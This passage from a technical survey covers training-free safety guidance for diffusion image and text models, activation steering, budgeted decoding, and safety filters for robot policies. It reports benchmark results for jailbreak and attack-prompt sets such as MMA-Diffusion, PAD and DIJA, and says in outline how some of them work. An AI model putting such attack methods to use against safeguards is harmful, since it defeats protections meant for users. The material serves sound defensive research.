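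With the exact $\beta$ at every step, an ideal sampler would draw from the conditional target, so the exact method is a hard restriction. Kim and colleagues use a yes-or-no division between safe and unsafe images, but the identity also holds if each image has a degree of acceptability $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, such as the share of people who find it acceptable. The image then counts as safe with weight $g$ and as unsafe with weight $1-g$. Choosing $g = \exp(-\lambda \cdot \mathrm{cost})$, for a cost that is never negative, gives the soft target.

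In practice nobody can compute $\beta$. By Bayes' rule it equals

$$\beta(x_t) = \frac{Z_{\text{unsafe}}\;p_{\text{unsafe},t}(x_t)}{Z_{\text{safe}}\;p_{\text{safe},t}(x_t)},$$

where the $Z$s are the total probabilities of unsafe and safe images and the $p$s are the densities of their noisy versions. The denominator would require comparing $x_t$ with every safe training image at every step, and the training sets contain billions. Kim and colleagues replace it with a constant. They collect $N$ unsafe reference images $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$ and use

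$$\beta(x_t) \approx \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q_t(x_t \mid x^{(n)}),$$

where $q_t(x_t \mid x^{(n)})$ is the density with which adding noise to reference $n$ would produce $x_t$, and $\eta$ is tuned by hand. The unsafe prediction is the average of the reference images, weighted by the same densities.

The stand-in for $\beta$ rises as a sample gets closer to the references, as the true $\beta$ usually does, but it doesn't account for how many safe images are nearby. For example, two noisy samples can be equally close to the unsafe references, with safe images four times as dense as unsafe ones around the first and equally dense around the second. The correct strengths are 0.25 and 1, but both samples get the same correction. To limit the damage, the software corrects a sample only if its estimated $\beta$ reaches a threshold, and only early in denoising, because later a blend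 of reference images acts as noise on the fine detail.

Kim's group tested the safe denoiser mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, with prompts that other researchers had designed to produce nude images. One set, MMA-Diffusion, avoids explicit words, which leaves a text-based defence little to detect. The unrestricted model produced unsafe images for 96.2 per cent of these prompts. SAFREE, which finds unsafe words in a prompt and alters their numerical representation, reduced this to 60.1 per cent. The safe denoiser alone reduced it to 63.3 per cent, and the two together reduced it to 46.9 per cent. An image normally takes 3.18 seconds to generate. The safe denoiser added 0.02 seconds when using 515 reference images, and SAFREE added about one second.

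These results support the claim that images can define a forbidden region that words miss. In a small demonstration, the model was asked for Barbie as "the face of the world's most famous paintings" and imitated Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. The prompt mentioned neither Munch nor the painting, so there was no word to remove. Nobody has a formula for Munch's style either, but with four versions of the painting as references to avoid, the style disappeared and Barbie remained.

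But nearly half of the MMA-Diffusion attacks still succeeded, so a user who needs a hard constraint can't rely on this method. The gains were smaller for broader harms. On CoPro, a set of prompts covering seven kinds of harm, the average probability of an inappropriate image fell from 22.3 to 18.7 per cent. Adding the safe denoiser to SAFREE lowered the average from 15.3 to 14.4 per cent but raised the probability for illegal activity from 14.4 to 16.1 per cent.

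The correction also works better when the forbidden region is small. Chihuahuas are a tiny part of one image model's training data. When told to draw one, the model produced a recognisable Chihuahua 68 per cent of the time without the correction and never with it. In another test, the correction was meant to stop a face generator from drawing women, but it only reduced their share of the output from 64.0 to 55.6 per cent. When most of the distribution is forbidden, the required $\beta$ is large almost everywhere, and an approximate $\beta$ falls well short of it.

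### Matching the push to the evidence

Researchers have since tried to estimate the right guidance strength for each sample. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a method from 2023, already varied its strength. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that SLD acts only when the predictions for the user's prompt and for a list of unsafe concepts are aligned. Kim and colleagues point out that its weight then grows with the distance between the two predictions, although a large distance suggests that the sample is safe. Dynamic Negative Guidance instead tracks the probability $w$ of the unwanted concept throughout denoising and uses the odds $w/(1-w)$, which match the exact formula.

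The odds are very sensitive when $w$ is near 1. In the example with data at $-1$ and $+1$, a sample with $w = 0.95$ has a model prediction of 0.9 and needs $\beta = 19$. An estimate of $w = 0.99$ would instead give $\beta = 99$ and send the prediction to $-9$. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) note that implementations cap the estimate for this reason, and argue that the probability is poorly defined for free text. For a classifier trained on a fixed list of animals, "not a Chihuahua" means the other animals on the list, but "not violent" covers almost every possible picture.

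Their own method avoids odds. It compares three of the network's noise predictions: $\epsilon_c$ for the user's prompt, $\epsilon_-$ for the unwanted concept and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for no prompt. The evidence that the concept is present is

$$\|\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing\|^2 - \|\epsilon_c - \epsilon_-\|^2,$$

which is large if the prompt has a strong effect and that effect resembles the concept's. The method adds up this evidence over the steps so far, with suitable weights, and includes a forecast based on the predicted final image. If the total $P$ stays below a threshold $\tau$, nothing changes. Otherwise the software makes the smallest change to $\epsilon_c$ that brings the total down to $\tau$, which is to subtract

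$$\frac{P - \tau}{k\,\|\Delta\|^2}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \epsilon_- - \epsilon_\varnothing,$$

where $k$ sets the weight of the forecast. This is the same kind of formula as the tangent correction for barrier functions, with a concept score in place of a distance. In one dimension, let $\epsilon_\varnothing = 0$, $\epsilon_- = 1$ and $\tau = 0$, and ignore the earlier steps. A prompt prediction of 0.8 moves to 0.5, halfway between the two, while a prediction of 0.2 stays where it is. Choi and colleagues found that multiplying the correction by a factor above 1 made removal more robust, so the push they recommend is no longer the smallest one.

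*Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) derives a strength of this kind for flow models. It builds the target from a wanted and an unwanted distribution, and the resulting push is weak where the unwanted distribution has relatively little density and grows as its share rises. A safety classifier could also supply the strength, but its scores would have to be calibrated. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that guidance by a safety score assumes the score is exactly proportional to the probability of being safe. Ranking images correctly isn't enough, since squaring every score leaves the ranking unchanged but doubles the push ($\nabla \log g^2 = 2\,\nabla \log g$).

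Two more methods also choose what kind of push to apply and where. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), or DSC, is an add-on for existing safeguards such as SLD and SAFREE. At each step it considers a direct correction and a milder one that protects the rest of the prompt. It measures how well each matches the evidence of unsafe content and how much it would disturb the legitimate part of the request. If both would disturb it too much, DSC adds no correction at that step. The paper's baseline figures match those of Kim's group, so the table combines results from both sources. It shows the percentage of attack prompts that still produced unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. SGF (Safety-Guided Flow) is a successor to the safe denoiser.

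| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 |
| SLD | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 |
| SLD + safe denoiser | 35.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| SLD + SGF | 22.8 | 35.3 | 29.7 |
| SLD + DSC | 8.9 | 6.0 | 16.9 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 |
| SAFREE + safe denoiser | 12.7 | 20.7 | 46.9 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 5.1 | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| SAFREE + DSC | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 |

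The large improvement from one generation of methods to the next supports the idea that guidance strength should depend on the current sample. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and nobody redesigned them to defeat DSC. The safety scores may also be too high. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) found that the usual yes-or-no classifiers often label meaningless noise as safe, so a method that wrecks the picture can score well. The image-quality figures in such papers wouldn't reveal this damage, because they come from harmless prompts rather than the attack prompts. Kil's group proposes four labels, which separate safe and relevant pictures from irrelevant ones.

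Kil and colleagues' method acts only when and where it finds evidence of a harmful concept. It starts once the prompt is changing the image in a direction close enough to that of the concept, and then stays on. The network's attention maps show which parts of the image match a specific example of the concept, such as a naked body, and the method pushes those parts away from that example and towards a paired safe one, such as a clothed person. The safe example gives the correction a target, which a purely negative push lacks. Kil and colleagues report that the method outperformed all the training-free methods they compared it with and matched methods that retrain the model.

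Faster samplers are a problem for any scheme that guides only the early steps. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out that SGF normally acts in the first 20 per cent of denoising, and that a four-step sampler has no step in that window. For their comparison, the researchers had to apply SGF's guidance throughout the run, including the late steps that its designers had left unguided to protect image quality.

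### From images to text

Diffusion language models also predict the finished sample at every step, so the safe denoiser carries over. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, published this extension, SAD, in May 2026. In these models, noise means blanks. At noise level $t$, each token of a clean text survives with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise becomes a blank. A reference text that agrees with all the tokens written so far therefore has probability

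$$q_t(x_t \mid x^{(n)}) = \alpha_t^{\,\text{matches}}\,(1-\alpha_t)^{\,\text{blanks}},$$

and a reference that disagrees with even one token has probability zero. The model writes its own text, so after a few steps it disagrees with every reference and the exact formula switches the guidance off. SAD gives each mismatch a small positive probability instead and adjusts for the length of the text. It applies the correction to log-probabilities, so that the result is still a valid distribution over tokens.

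Yusuf, Jiang and Park tested SAD on the research model MDLM, using prompts that tend to draw out toxic continuations. With 1,000 toxic texts as references, the share of unsafe outputs fell from 38.4 to 32.6 per cent. For LLaDA, with 500 references, it fell from 19.8 to 14.8 per cent. These gains are modest, but SAD takes little compute. It matched the safety of a particle method that used eight parallel samples, and ran about 29 times faster.

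SAD's effect on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, varied with the attack. PAD, which exploits parallel denoising, succeeded against the chat version of LLaDA 45.6 per cent of the time without SAD and 29.6 per cent with it. The success rate of DIJA, which places harmful text around blanks for the model to fill in, fell only from 59.5 to 57.4 per cent. SAD cannot change the user's text, and the blanks have to fit it. The figures slightly overstate the method's benefit because Yusuf and colleagues report the best setting for each defence.

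When LLaDA received plain harmful requests, SAD barely changed the attack success rate (4.6 per cent without it and 4.2 with it), but as a side effect the share of refusals fell from 87.4 to 6.6 per cent. A judge that scores only harm doesn't show whether the replies that replaced those refusals were useful, evasive or incoherent.

Yusuf's group states that SAD "is not a safety certificate" and that its performance depends on how well the references cover the forbidden region. They recommend retraining if there is about as much unsafe material as safe material. This is consistent with the weak result on women's faces. The method suits a small set of known texts much better, and the group also used it to make a model less likely to reproduce passages from its training data.

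### Steering the activations

SAD changes token probabilities, the network's final output. *Activation steering* instead changes the hidden states, or activations, that the network computes along the way. Researchers run the model on harmful and on safe responses and average its hidden states over each group. Subtracting the safe average from the harmful one and scaling the result to length one gives a steering vector $v$ that points towards harm. The only extra computation during generation is subtracting $a\,v$ from each hidden state $h$, where $a$ is the chosen strength.

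Like a fixed negative prompt, a fixed $a$ pushes harmless states as hard as harmful ones. A conditional version first tests which side a state is on. With $m$ halfway between the two averages, a state is closer to the harmful average exactly when

$$\langle h - m,\; v \rangle > 0.$$

Suppose the harmful average is (3, 1) and the safe one is (1, 1), so $v = (1, 0)$ and $m = (2, 1)$. A state at (2.5, 4) has a score of 0.5 and gets the correction. A state at (1.2, 4) has a score of $-0.8$ and stays where it is. Unconditional steering with $a = 1$ would move that second state to (0.2, 4), well past the safe average.

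In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) use this test in SADDER, an October 2026 revision of SAD. The test decides which positions in the text look risky, and SADDER applies SAD's correction only to those, without adding the vector to the hidden states. They report a better balance of safety, text quality and computing time than earlier methods, on unsafe continuations and on jailbreaks. A graded version of the test did no better than the on-off one.

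The paper also proves that the revised correction is exact if and only if its strength at each position equals the odds that the text is unsafe there. A hand-tuned $\eta$ won't generally satisfy this. Where the test switches the correction off, the strength is zero, which is exact only if the probability of unsafe text is also zero. SADDER thus improves where to push in practice, but it is still difficult to know how hard to push.

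Researchers have also changed hidden states directly in diffusion language models. Yusuf, Jiang and Park describe ILRR, a 2026 method that moves the hidden states of the text being generated towards those of a reference text with the desired tone. It needs one extra pass through the network per step. It is meant to transfer attributes such as sentiment or low toxicity, so it makes a tone more likely but does not rule out any outputs.

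### A budget for harm

Guidance for an autoregressive model has to work on partial replies. In *guided decoding*, the model proposes several continuations, and the software ranks them by a separate score and keeps the best. InferenceGuard, from *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), extends this procedure by assigning each new token a safety cost $c_t \ge 0$ and limiting each reply's total cost to $d$.

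The usual way to state such a limit is that the *average* cost must not exceed $d$. If $d = 1$, a model whose replies cost 0 half of the time and 2 the other half meets that limit, though half of its replies overspend. Ji's group wants every reply to stay within the budget, so they make the remaining budget $z$ part of the state:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. With $\gamma = 1$, a budget of 1 and successive costs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the remaining budget is 0.7, then 0.2, then $-0.2$. Once the remaining budget is zero or less, the reply incurs an infinite penalty, and it cannot recover because costs are never negative.

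The guarantee follows from the infinite penalty for exhausting the budget. A policy with any positive chance of exhausting it would have an infinite expected penalty, so a policy with a finite expected total stays within the budget with probability one, or "almost surely". The software has to use a large finite penalty instead. Ji and colleagues treat this case separately in their proof because the reply's gains on the task can in principle outweigh a finite penalty.

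InferenceGuard trains a small network, called a critic, to predict how a partial reply will turn out. The critic takes the language model's hidden states and the remaining budget as input, so the same partial reply can rank differently depending on how much budget is left. The critic plays the same role as the learned estimate of $c$ in SHIM, but it predicts a cost, while SHIM predicts the chance of an allowed ending.

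In tests, the program produced safe replies 91.04 per cent of the time with Alpaca-7B and every time with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. Both are small, old models. The Alpaca-7B result falls short of the theorem because the theorem concerns a policy that solves the whole planning problem, while the program ranks a limited number of continuations with an imperfect critic. If all of those continuations are unsafe, the program has to choose an unsafe one.

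Even a perfect solution would be safe only by the cost function's definition of safety, and in these experiments the costs came from other language models. Suppose a cost model passes every harmless reply but misses 2 per cent of the harmful ones, and the system returns a random reply from those that pass. If 20 per cent of the candidate replies to an ordinary prompt are harmful, the returned reply is harmful with probability $0.004/0.804$, or about 0.5 per cent. If a hostile prompt makes 95 per cent of the candidates harmful, the probability rises to $0.019/0.069$, or about 28 per cent. In both cases the system is almost surely safe by its own definition, because every reply it returns is within budget.

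## The case for filtering actions outside the generator

A robot policy can do damage only through the commands that reach the motors. Many control engineers therefore leave the generator unchanged and add a small program after it, called an *action filter*. The filter checks each proposed command against a rule about physical space and changes the command only as much as the rule requires.

The main reason to filter actions outside the generator is that people can prove the filter works. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, has 7 billion parameters, and nobody can prove how it will move in a kitchen it has never seen. The filter solves a short geometric problem, and the proof that it works does not depend on the policy, so engineers can replace or retrain the policy and keep the filter. Speed is another reason to use a separate filter. Such policies produce actions in *chunks* of perhaps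 ten at a time, and Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues point out in *VLPSA* (2026) that new chunks arrive more slowly than the robot's controller runs. A check that acts only on whole chunks will react late when someone reaches into the workspace. Better training data does not seem to remove the need for a filter either. On the simulated benchmark *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), more varied demonstrations improved safety but left a gap between completing tasks and complying strictly with safety rules.

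### The smallest safe change

Let $u_{\text{policy}}$ be the velocity that the policy proposes and $h(x)$ the barrier function for the robot's current position $x$. The filter computes

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot u \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

The left side of the condition is the rate at which $h$ changes if the robot moves with velocity $u$. The condition is the continuous-time form of the rule that $h(\text{next})$ must be at least $(1-a)\,h(\text{now})$. With 20 commands per second and $\alpha = 10$ per second, $a$ is 0.5. The filter's optimization problem is a quadratic program, like the one *SafeDiffuser* solves during denoising, and the computer solves a new one at every control step.

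Suppose the household robot's gripper is 5 centimetres from a vase, $h$ is that distance and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. The gripper may then approach the vase at up to 10 centimetres per second. If the policy proposes moving at 30 centimetres per second towards the vase and 20 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 10 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. It also leaves commands to move away from the vase unchanged.

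For a fixed obstacle and a robot that can stop at once, the program always has a solution when $h$ is not negative, because standing still meets the condition. A solution may not exist if the obstacle moves. For example, if the vase stands on a trolley that approaches at 30 centimetres per second, the gripper has to retreat at 20 or more, and if a second obstacle is closing in from behind, there may be no permitted command.

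### AEGIS: from a camera image to a corrected command

The quadratic program needs the position and shape of the obstacle, but a vision-language-action model outputs only motor commands. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, filled this gap with a system called AEGIS, which works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and a picture of the scene and names the single most critical obstacle, for example a red milk carton.
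2. An object detector locates the carton in the picture and returns a box around it.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the pixels in the box into points in space. The software discards points outside the workspace and the fifth of the points farthest from the centre, then keeps the largest cluster.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. The gripper has an ellipsoid of its own.
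5. Twenty times a second, the quadratic program checks the policy's command and corrects it if necessary.

AEGIS computes $h$ as the signed distance from a plane touching the gripper's ellipsoid to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If the distance is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids. The program can turn the plane as the gripper moves, which avoids needlessly cautious corrections. All this takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, roughly 1/47 of the time the policy needs.

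Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if it starts clear of it and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects. The second condition may fail because the third step of their pipeline discards a fifth of the points, which may include a real part of the carton, such as its spout.

For testing, the group built SafeLIBERO, which adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. The obstacle stands either near the target (Level I) or in the arm's path (Level II). Each of the 32 resulting scenarios runs for 50 episodes with different object positions. The *collision avoidance rate* is the share of episodes without a collision, and the *task success rate* is the share in which the robot finishes the task in time. A third measure is average episode length. A collision does not end the episode, so a robot that hits an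 obstacle and then finishes the task in time still counts as successful.

The table gives the results in per cent for $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model based on flow matching. In half of the tests the gripper could move but not rotate.

| | Collision avoidance | Task success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, no rotation | 18.7 | 50.9 | 35.8 |
| With AEGIS, no rotation | 77.9 | 68.1 | 43.8 |
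| $\pi_{0.5}$, full motion | 17.1 | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| With AEGIS, full motion | 68.9 | 67.5 | 46.3 |

Although the filter only restricts the policy, it raised the policy's average success rate. Without the filter, the arm often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the object it was supposed to pick up. But on long tasks with full motion, success fell by 8 points. Hu's group observed that the filter can lift the arm to heights that are rare in the training data, where the policy may behave erratically and fail to bring the arm back.

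The group attributes the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the system identifies the wrong obstacle, misplaces it or fits an ellipsoid that is too small. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something. The group reports that 77.9 per cent of episodes were collision-free and 68.1 per cent were successful, but not how many were both. That share could be anywhere from 46 to 68 per cent.

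### Deadlock

Suppose a round pillar with a radius of 10 centimetres stands exactly between the gripper and the cup. The gripper is treated as a point, and the policy always proposes moving straight towards the cup at 20 centimetres per second. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter does nothing until the gripper is 10 centimetres from the pillar. After that, the permitted speed falls in proportion to the distance, to 10 centimetres per second at 5 centimetres and 2 centimetres per second at 1 centimetre. The gripper effectively stops just short of the pillar.

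Moving sideways would also be safe, but at the pillar's surface, doing so at full speed changes the command by 28 centimetres per second, while stopping changes it by only 20. The program therefore cancels the forward motion, and since nothing has changed by the next step, it does the same again. This is a *deadlock*. Unlike in a dead end, the robot can obey the constraint forever, but it never reaches the cup.

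A slight offset is enough for the gripper to get past a round pillar. If it arrives 1 centimetre off the line and the cup is 30 centimetres behind the pillar's centre, part of the command points along the surface, and the gripper starts to slide round at about 1.5 centimetres per second. A wide flat panel facing the gripper is worse, because the sideways part of the command carries the gripper from any starting point in front of the panel to the spot directly opposite the cup, where it stays.

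A real policy keeps receiving new images and may escape such a trap. On SafeLIBERO without rotation, episodes were slightly shorter with AEGIS than without it (262 steps against 278), so deadlock cannot have dominated there. But in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026), filtering one action at a time often led to long detours or deadlock when a simulated point robot faced a rectangular obstacle.

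### Looking further ahead

English and colleagues trace both problems to short-sightedness. A filter that checks only the next action intervenes when the obstacle is already close, and by then it needs a large correction. Their remedy moves the barrier condition inside the denoising process of $\pi_{0.5}$, which produces ten actions together. After every denoising step, the software adds up the proposed velocities to predict the gripper's next ten positions:

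$$p_j = p_0 + \Delta t \sum_{k=1}^{j} a_k.$$

If the barrier value falls too fast between any two neighbouring positions, a solver finds the smallest change to all ten actions that repairs the path. The network then continues denoising from the corrected chunk.

Suppose the gripper has to be 5 centimetres further to the left by the tenth action. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of squares, is half a centimetre in each of the ten actions, for a total of 2.5. Making the whole change in the last action would give 25. At SafeLIBERO's 20 actions per second, though, ten actions cover only half a second. A path aimed exactly at the middle of an obstacle still has no preferred side, so this method relies partly on random noise and the network to start a detour.

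On SafeLIBERO, the method avoided collisions in 82.8 per cent of episodes and completed 81.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 77.9 and 68.1 per cent for AEGIS without rotation. On long tasks, the completion rates were 76.8 and 43.8 per cent. But English's group took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras, and perception errors cause many of its collisions. The new method also seems to have had more time. AEGIS episodes ended after 300 steps, or 550 for long tasks, whereas the new method's episodes averaged 484 steps on one ordinary task and 581 on one long task. The 5-point lead in collision avoidance may therefore be weak evidence that looking ahead helps. The gain on long tasks is better evidence, although extra time would help there too.

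An outside filter can also use the whole chunk. Wilkinson and colleagues join the actions of a chunk into a continuous path, and a fast controller steers the gripper along it. The controller treats the barrier condition as a hard constraint and following the path as a soft goal, so it deviates only as far as safety requires. The robot can leave the path to avoid something and then return to it, without any change to the policy.

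Their filter also protects the whole arm, not just the gripper. It finds $h$ by solving Poisson's equation, $\nabla^2 h = f$ with a negative $f$, in the free space around the robot, with $h = 0$ on every obstacle's surface. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and 1 metre and $f = -2$, the solution is $h(x) = x(1-x)$, which is zero at both walls and highest halfway between them. In three dimensions, a single solution covers obstacles of any shape. The software checks $h$ at many points on the arm and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between these points, so that no obstacle can pass between them undetected. When the robot picks up an object, the software adds points for the object.

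On SafeLIBERO this filter raised collision avoidance from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent, and the robot also completed more tasks. The guarantee still requires the perceived obstacles to be at least as large as the real ones. If that condition is met, the result is good evidence that many of the collisions AEGIS fails to prevent come from its crude model of the arm and the scene, which engineers can improve without changing the generator.

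### Braking along the intended path

A more basic objection is that a policy trained on demonstrations is reliable only in situations like the demonstrated ones. A filter that pushes the robot off its path, as AEGIS does when it lifts the arm too high, takes the robot out of those situations. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues therefore propose to change only the timing of the robot's motion. Their filter, PACS, slows or stops the robot but never moves it off the path that the policy chose.

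PACS first turns a chunk into a smooth trajectory. Before each short step, it plans that step followed by a complete stop on the same path. It then computes everywhere a nearby person or object could reach in the meantime, given a maximum speed. For example, if the robot needs 0.2 seconds to stop and a hand moves at no more than 1 metre per second, the robot has to allow for the hand coming 20 centimetres closer. PACS also computes everywhere the robot could be during that time. If the two regions do not overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the stop it verified a step earlier. The robot therefore always has a safe stop available, by the same kind of induction as for barrier functions.

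For tasks that require touch, a second rule permits contact as long as the robot's kinetic energy stays below an injury threshold. Römer and colleagues set the threshold at 0.265 joules for a freely moving hand and 0.001 joules for a fork near the face. They also give the policy images and joint angles but no velocities, so that its inputs still resemble its training data when the robot slows or stops.

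In three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table, PACS completed 69 per cent of runs under the no-contact rule. The same controller with its safety checks off completed 70 per cent, and a barrier filter completed 4 per cent. Barrier filters raised success on SafeLIBERO, so the 4 per cent figure is probably partly due to this particular set-up. The physical experiment is more informative. A robot arm had to sort red blocks into a box while a person took away the green ones, and it succeeded in 80 per cent of 30 runs with PACS and 43 per cent with the barrier filter. In the recorded paths, the barrier filter pushed the arm into regions that the demonstrations did not cover.

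Braking works because the person's hand eventually moves away. PACS would stop in front of the pillar and stay there forever, which is the same deadlock as before. Römer's group therefore restrict the method to moving obstacles. A household robot would need to brake for people and steer around furniture, and a filter that does both needs a rule for when to leave the familiar path.

### Keeping the obstacles up to date

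AEGIS identifies its obstacle only once at the start of an episode, because the vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. If the milk carton then moves, the filter still keeps the arm away from the carton's old position. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, keep the initial identification but shift the ellipsoid every five steps by tracking patches of pixels from one camera frame to the next. Their filter also covers the wrist and forearm. Across six patterns of obstacle motion, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent, and the share that were both successful and collision-free rose from 29.4 to 50.4 per cent. On a small physical arm, collisions fell from 11 in 16 episodes to 3 in 16. Agarwal and Raghunathan claim no guarantee for moving obstacles. If the quadratic program has no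 solution, which is when the situation is most dangerous, the software executes the policy's original command.

A filter that tracks every object must also exempt the target, because treating the cup as an obstacle will stop the robot from grasping it. In a task with several parts, the target changes. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy itself to identify the current target. Transformer networks contain many *attention heads*, each of which computes how strongly the output draws on each patch of the image. In $\pi_{0.5}$, one head in the twelfth layer concentrates on the object the arm is about to approach. The researchers found it by logging all the heads in just four episodes.

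The KNOWS filter adds up the attention that falls on each object over recent frames and divides it by the object's area in the image to get a density. A bowl that covers 4 patches and receives 0.4 of the attention has a density of 0.1, while a carton that covers 10 patches and receives 0.5 has a density of 0.05, so the filter treats the bowl as the target and the carton as an obstacle. If no object has a clear lead, it treats all of them as obstacles. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds because the policy already computes most of it. If the quadratic program has no solution, the robot stops.

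Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared KNOWS with a filter that receives the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updates it. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over the four groups of tasks. "Safe success" means the robot finished the task without a collision.

| | Fixed obstacles: collisions | Fixed obstacles: safe success | Moving obstacles: collisions | Moving obstacles: safe success |
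|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82.3 | 15.8 | 76.3 | 21.4 |
| Obstacle set once | 20.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 | 25.5 |
| KNOWS | 27.4 | 56.8 | 26.9 | 55.8 |

With fixed obstacles, KNOWS did slightly worse than a filter with perfect information, a respectable result for a filter that relies on cameras. With moving obstacles it did far better, but so would almost any filter that updates the obstacles' positions. The experiment shows that updating is necessary, but measuring how much the attention signal adds would require a comparison with a filter that tracks the obstacles and identifies the target in some other way. KNOWS also uses a relaxed version of the separating-plane condition, which its designers describe as a practical margin, not a proof of safety. Like AEGIS, it protects only the gripper.

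### Fewer collisions, unfinished tasks

*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the quadratic program with a policy much smaller than the main model. The large model stays frozen, and its chunk of eight actions becomes a reference path. The small policy, with about 4.6 million parameters, takes in this path, the state of the arm and the obstacles' positions and sizes, and outputs the commands the robot executes. It is trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, which rewards finishing the task and staying near the path and penalises collisions. The reward for following the path ignores timing, so the small policy can wait for an obstacle to pass, or go round it, and then carry on.

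The researchers compared the small policy with AEGIS-style filters tuned for each task and given exact obstacle positions. Across three tasks with fixed and moving obstacles, the small policy completed an average of 52.8 per cent of episodes without a collision, against 23.7 for the best filter. The results for picking up a cube among fixed obstacles explain much of the gap. A filter that also protected the arm's links collided in 22.5 per cent of episodes and the small policy in 23.2, but the filter completed the task safely in only 15.2 per cent, against 52.2 for the small policy. The filter failed without any contact in 62 per cent of episodes, and the small policy in 25.

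Zou and colleagues inspected these failures. Slight corrections during a grasp often made the gripper miss the cube, and large detours left the arm where the frozen model could not recover. With moving obstacles, some episodes failed so early that the robot never reached the obstacle, which lowered the collision rate for the wrong reason. When the group trained the small policy without the reference path as an ablation, the robot collided in only 1.6 per cent of episodes with moving obstacles but never succeeded in picking up the cube.

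The small policy has an advantage in this comparison because its training rewarded success on these tasks, while the filters had no such training. Even without obstacles, it raised success at stowing household objects from 61.4 to 70.6 per cent, so some of its lead over the filters comes from extra skill at the task. Its learned behaviour also lacks a proof of safety, which was the original reason for using an outside layer. With obstacles present, it still collided in 8 to 34 per cent of episodes, depending on the task.

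## The case for prompting or retraining instead

A filter can push a robot off its path, a mask can steer a program towards the wrong function, and a projection can send a plan through a wall. These failures occur partly because the generator produces its output without taking the rule into account. It makes no allowance for the correction and may perform poorly after it. Some researchers would therefore put the rule in the prompt or train the generator further to follow it.

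### Telling the model the rule

Language models and vision-language-action models already take written instructions, so the owner of the household robot could add "do not go through the bedroom" to the request for a cup. This needs no map, distance function or model of motion, and it also works for rules that nobody can turn into a formula, such as "don't wake the baby". A mask that removes the word "price" from a reply will let through "it costs a fortune", which a model that understands the rule would avoid.

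A written rule can also produce better behaviour than the conditional target. That target keeps the odds the model gives without the rule, so the corridor stays three times as likely as the balcony whatever the reason for closing the bedroom. If the rule includes the reason, such as a baby asleep in the bedroom, a capable model might take the balcony because the corridor floor creaks.

A prompt can change the probabilities of a model's outputs, but it can't turn a rule into a hard constraint, because a standard language model gives every token some probability. If a model obeys each rule 98 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, it obeys all of them 82 per cent of the time when there are ten rules and 55 per cent of the time when there are thirty. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, agents running on closed frontier models of 2025 followed their rules only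 about four times in five without a guardrail, though newer models may do better.

In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of giving a written rule to a robot policy. They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ to fly a simulated drone through warehouses, then trained it to obey rules in signal temporal logic, such as staying below a certain height until a deadline. One version received the formula as text after the ordinary instruction. In the other, a separate network processed the formula as a graph of its operators and passed the result to the policy. Both versions first learned to imitate flights that satisfied the rule, then to prefer such flights over similar ones that broke it.

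The table shows the percentage of flights that satisfied the rule. The policy in the first row never received the rule, so it complied only by chance.

| | Rules used in training | Same kinds of rule, new numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without the rule | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Rule as text | 66.5 | 70.1 |
| Rule through the separate network | 82.0 | 74.8 |

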